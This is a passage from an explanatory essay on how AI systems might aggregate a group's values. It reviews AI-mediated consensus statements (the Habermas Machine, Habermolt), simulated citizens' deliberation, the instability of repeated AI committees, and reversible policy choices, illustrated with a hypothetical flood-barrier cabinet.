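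Edelman and colleagues describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. An adviser would benefit from knowing that the environment minister opposes the barrier because she thinks it won't work, since an engineer can check that. However, recording reasons doesn't make a group coherent. Unlike an adviser with only a list of preferences, one with a thick model would see that the majorities' reasons contradict the cabinet's decision not to build, but would still need a rule for resolving the contradiction.

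### Statements drafted by an AI mediator

An AI can help people write a statement that they all accept, instead of collecting values from each person separately. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built an early version of such a system at the AI company DeepMind and described it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. A total of 3,211 British participants, in small groups, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements from each group's opinions. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

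Participants preferred these statements to those of ordinary language models more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so the statements weren't just pleasant generalities.

In one example of such agreement, two of three participants thought most speed limits were fine, and the third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The model drafted a statement that current limits were appropriate but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. The third participant did not get lower limits but got a concession on a related matter. This may well be a good compromise, but an AI that took it as the group's considered value would have no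 record that anyone wanted lower limits.

Bakker and colleagues also tried different rules for combining the predicted ratings, including one that picks the draft whose lowest rating from any group member is highest. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the result. This may be because the 16 drafts were based on the same opinions and were so similar that it hardly mattered which one a rule selected. The choice of rule can still reverse a decision between options as different as a barrier and relocation.

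#### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Members of a small group write their opinions in private, rank the AI's drafts, criticise the winner in private, and then rank revised drafts. The rule that combines their rankings prevents near-copies of a draft from changing which idea wins.

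The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a group member whom the researchers had trained and paid to mediate. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI would do better than an experienced diplomat.

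Tessler and colleagues also measured "group agreement", the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. It rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides and turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five groups. Agreement did not rise when members only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did rise in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. This suggests that mediation matters more than whether the mediator is a machine.

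The results on minorities are mixed but fairly encouraging. On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority view. That view had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after members' criticism. But the initial majority gained support in about 30% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

In one part of the study, a representative sample of 200 people was split into groups that all discussed the same nine questions. On five of these, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. If each group's conclusions had been entirely path-dependent, determined by who spoke first or which draft the group happened to see, the shifts should have cancelled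 out.

All the groups used the same machine, so a bias in the machine could have produced the same pattern. Tessler and colleagues looked for evidence that groups moved towards whichever side the drafts favoured, and found none. They called their analysis of shared shifts exploratory, and the evidence was marginal for three of the five questions. Groups that moved in the same direction may also have ended up with different views.

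The machine takes each question separately, without checking its answers against one another, so the cabinet could still endorse statements that contradict one another. The AI can also introduce its own order effect, because the order in which it reads the opinions can affect the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a similar British experiment in which researchers put each group's opinions into about 20 random orders to reduce this effect.

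Some critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. But an AI that has to act can't do much with such a statement. "We remain divided over the barrier" may be accurate and widely endorsed, but the flood agency can't use it to decide whether to start building.

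#### Sending an agent instead

Mediation takes time because people have to write, read and rank statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins debates when the user is away. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting rule that can handle cycles picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents.

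The agents made their users sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same words about technical safety governance. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Such agents could agree easily because they have the same habits, whatever their users think.

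### Simulated publics

Real deliberation is slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that small forums achieve real discussion but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people with little discussion. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that language models could imitate the small forums. He presented this as a concrete step towards CEV with the technology of the day, and it had four steps:

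- Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer a request about abortion.
- Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say.
- Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and views.
- For each new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, and combine their conclusions.

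Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT answer that would let a user dispute it and start a simulated debate within minutes. He didn't want simulations to replace real forums for important decisions. But a reasonably representative forum costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could run one for each of the millions of small judgements an AI makes. His simulated citizens would have present-day values, and developers would record new debates as people changed their minds, whereas CEV would try to predict those changes.

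He listed many drawbacks himself, including that models might stereotype the people they imitate, that the result would depend heavily on how the system combined conclusions, and that nobody would be responsible for a bad decision. He also saw the central difficulty of extrapolation. People often change their values as they receive more education, so it is unclear how to make a simulated citizen better at deliberating without turning them into someone else.

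Researchers have since tested the idea with much newer models, and the results are poor. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models the profiles of Korean citizens and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of agents choosing a position differed from the share of real people by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. When one group of Koreans favoured a policy more than another group, the agents showed the same difference in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

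The debates looked realistic, with agents answering one another's arguments and between 35% and 50% of them changing sides. But when Jang and colleagues had the agents write their speeches without seeing anyone else's, the groups ended up with almost the same balance of opinion in five of the six models. Far fewer agents changed sides when a single line reminded them of their starting positions. Agents based on the survey answers of 498 participants in a 2017 Korean deliberative poll about nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce the opinions recorded in that poll or how they changed.

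Simulated groups also agree too much. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from a real participant's first answer. The fairest comparison is with the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke.

| Who discussed the puzzle | Groups that ended in full agreement |
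|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Agents in chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

The agents' agreement did not show that they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 74% of all the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Shao tested only two model families on one puzzle, and this puzzle has a correct answer, unlike most questions of value. But an AI following CEV would act where extrapolated wishes agree, so a simulation that exaggerates agreement would make it act when it should hold back.

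These findings support Leike's caution about important decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further, arguing for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions but using them to help citizens inform themselves and hold leaders to account. Jang and colleagues see a similar role for simulated debates, which can reveal arguments officials have missed, even if they can't show how many people would accept those arguments.

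### Running the process several times

Any of these processes can give a different answer for accidental reasons. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) shows that this can happen even with deterministic committees. One precaution is to repeat the process and report where the results differ. Leike proposed doing this with different simulated citizens and different ways of combining their conclusions.

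Each committee of five AI agents discussed a policy problem for 20 rounds and chose one of three options. The researchers set up the software so that an exact repeat always gave the same result. They then made 20 versions of each of 12 problems, changing the wording or formatting but not the facts or options. These changes often altered the final recommendation. Committees whose members judged once, without discussion, were usually less sensitive to the changes, so discussion tended to magnify small differences.

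Commercial models gave varying results even when the researchers kept the wording the same and chose the setting meant to minimise randomness. Shimao and colleagues measured how fast repeated discussions of one health problem drifted apart. Their figures imply that the gap grew about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 in committees of identical agents, and about fivefold in committees that mixed models from different companies. Letting agents see fewer of the earlier arguments slowed the drift. The models were small or are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

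Jang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their groups tended to finish close together wherever they started. But they averaged over many groups, so single discussions may still have varied. On five of seven questions, the Korean public's real opinion lay outside the range in which the simulated groups finished, so repeating the simulation would have produced a stable answer that misrepresented the public.

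The number of repeats matters too. For cases where every run so far has reached the same conclusion, the table gives the highest rate of disagreement that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

| Runs, all with the same conclusion | Share of future runs that could still differ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Running an AI committee a hundred times may take an afternoon, but holding a hundred citizens' forums would cost tens of millions of dollars by Leike's estimate, and each would need new participants. A government could afford perhaps two or three forums on a major question, enough to reveal a large difference between their results but not to rule one out. The AI runs should also vary the order of questions, the briefing materials and the voting rule, because a process can give the same answer every time simply because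 its rules never change.

### Acting only on what is stable

Once the AI has results from several runs, it could act only on conclusions that appear in all of them. Anthropic's experiment applied a version of this idea to groups of voters instead of repeated runs, by requiring support from both opinion groups.

An AI that acts only on answers that appear in every run may be unable to decide. Suppose it runs the flood-barrier cabinet's discussion three times, with a different question last each time. The cabinet reaches a different set of conclusions in each run, and no answer appears in all three, so the AI would do nothing. If it took the most common answer to each question instead, it would conclude that the risk is high, that a barrier would work, and that the cabinet shouldn't build one, which is the same contradiction the cabinet started with. The AI could avoid the contradiction by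 counting complete sets of answers, but here each set appears once, so none is the most common.

Doing nothing can also harm people. If the chance of a bad flood is 5% a year, a town that deliberates for two more years faces a nearly 10% chance of one in that time. A strict standard of stability makes more sense for actions that can do great harm, such as demolishing a neighbourhood, than for closing a road for an afternoon. The AI also needs a default for cases where nothing is stable, and as in Nash bargaining, the choice of default favours some members over others. Handing the question back to the ministers is probably the least bad default, because they have the authority to decide even when they contradict themselves.

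### Keeping decisions reversible

A government that can't wait for a stable answer can choose an option it can undo. Suppose a permanent barrier costs £40 million and renting a temporary one for two years costs £8 million. If there is a 30% chance that the cabinet will settle on relocation in that time, and so not need the permanent barrier, renting saves an expected £12 million, which is more than the rent. If the chance is only 10%, the expected saving is £4 million and the cabinet should build now. Evidence that the decision depends on accidents of procedure is a reason to think the chance is high.

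Habermolt has tried making opinions reversible. Users can edit anything their agent has written, the site recalculates the winning statement after every change, and debates have no automatic end. It also emails users each week about an action that may have misrepresented them. But the site only produces statements, which are much easier to withdraw than a barrier. Legislatures make laws easier to revisit with sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. These give later members a chance to reconsider, but they also mean repeating the argument every few years and giving opponents a new opportunity to block the law.

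Some policies work only if people believe they will last. Residents won't sell their homes and move if they think the next cabinet may cancel the relocation, and an employer won't open a factory behind a barrier that the government may take down in two years.
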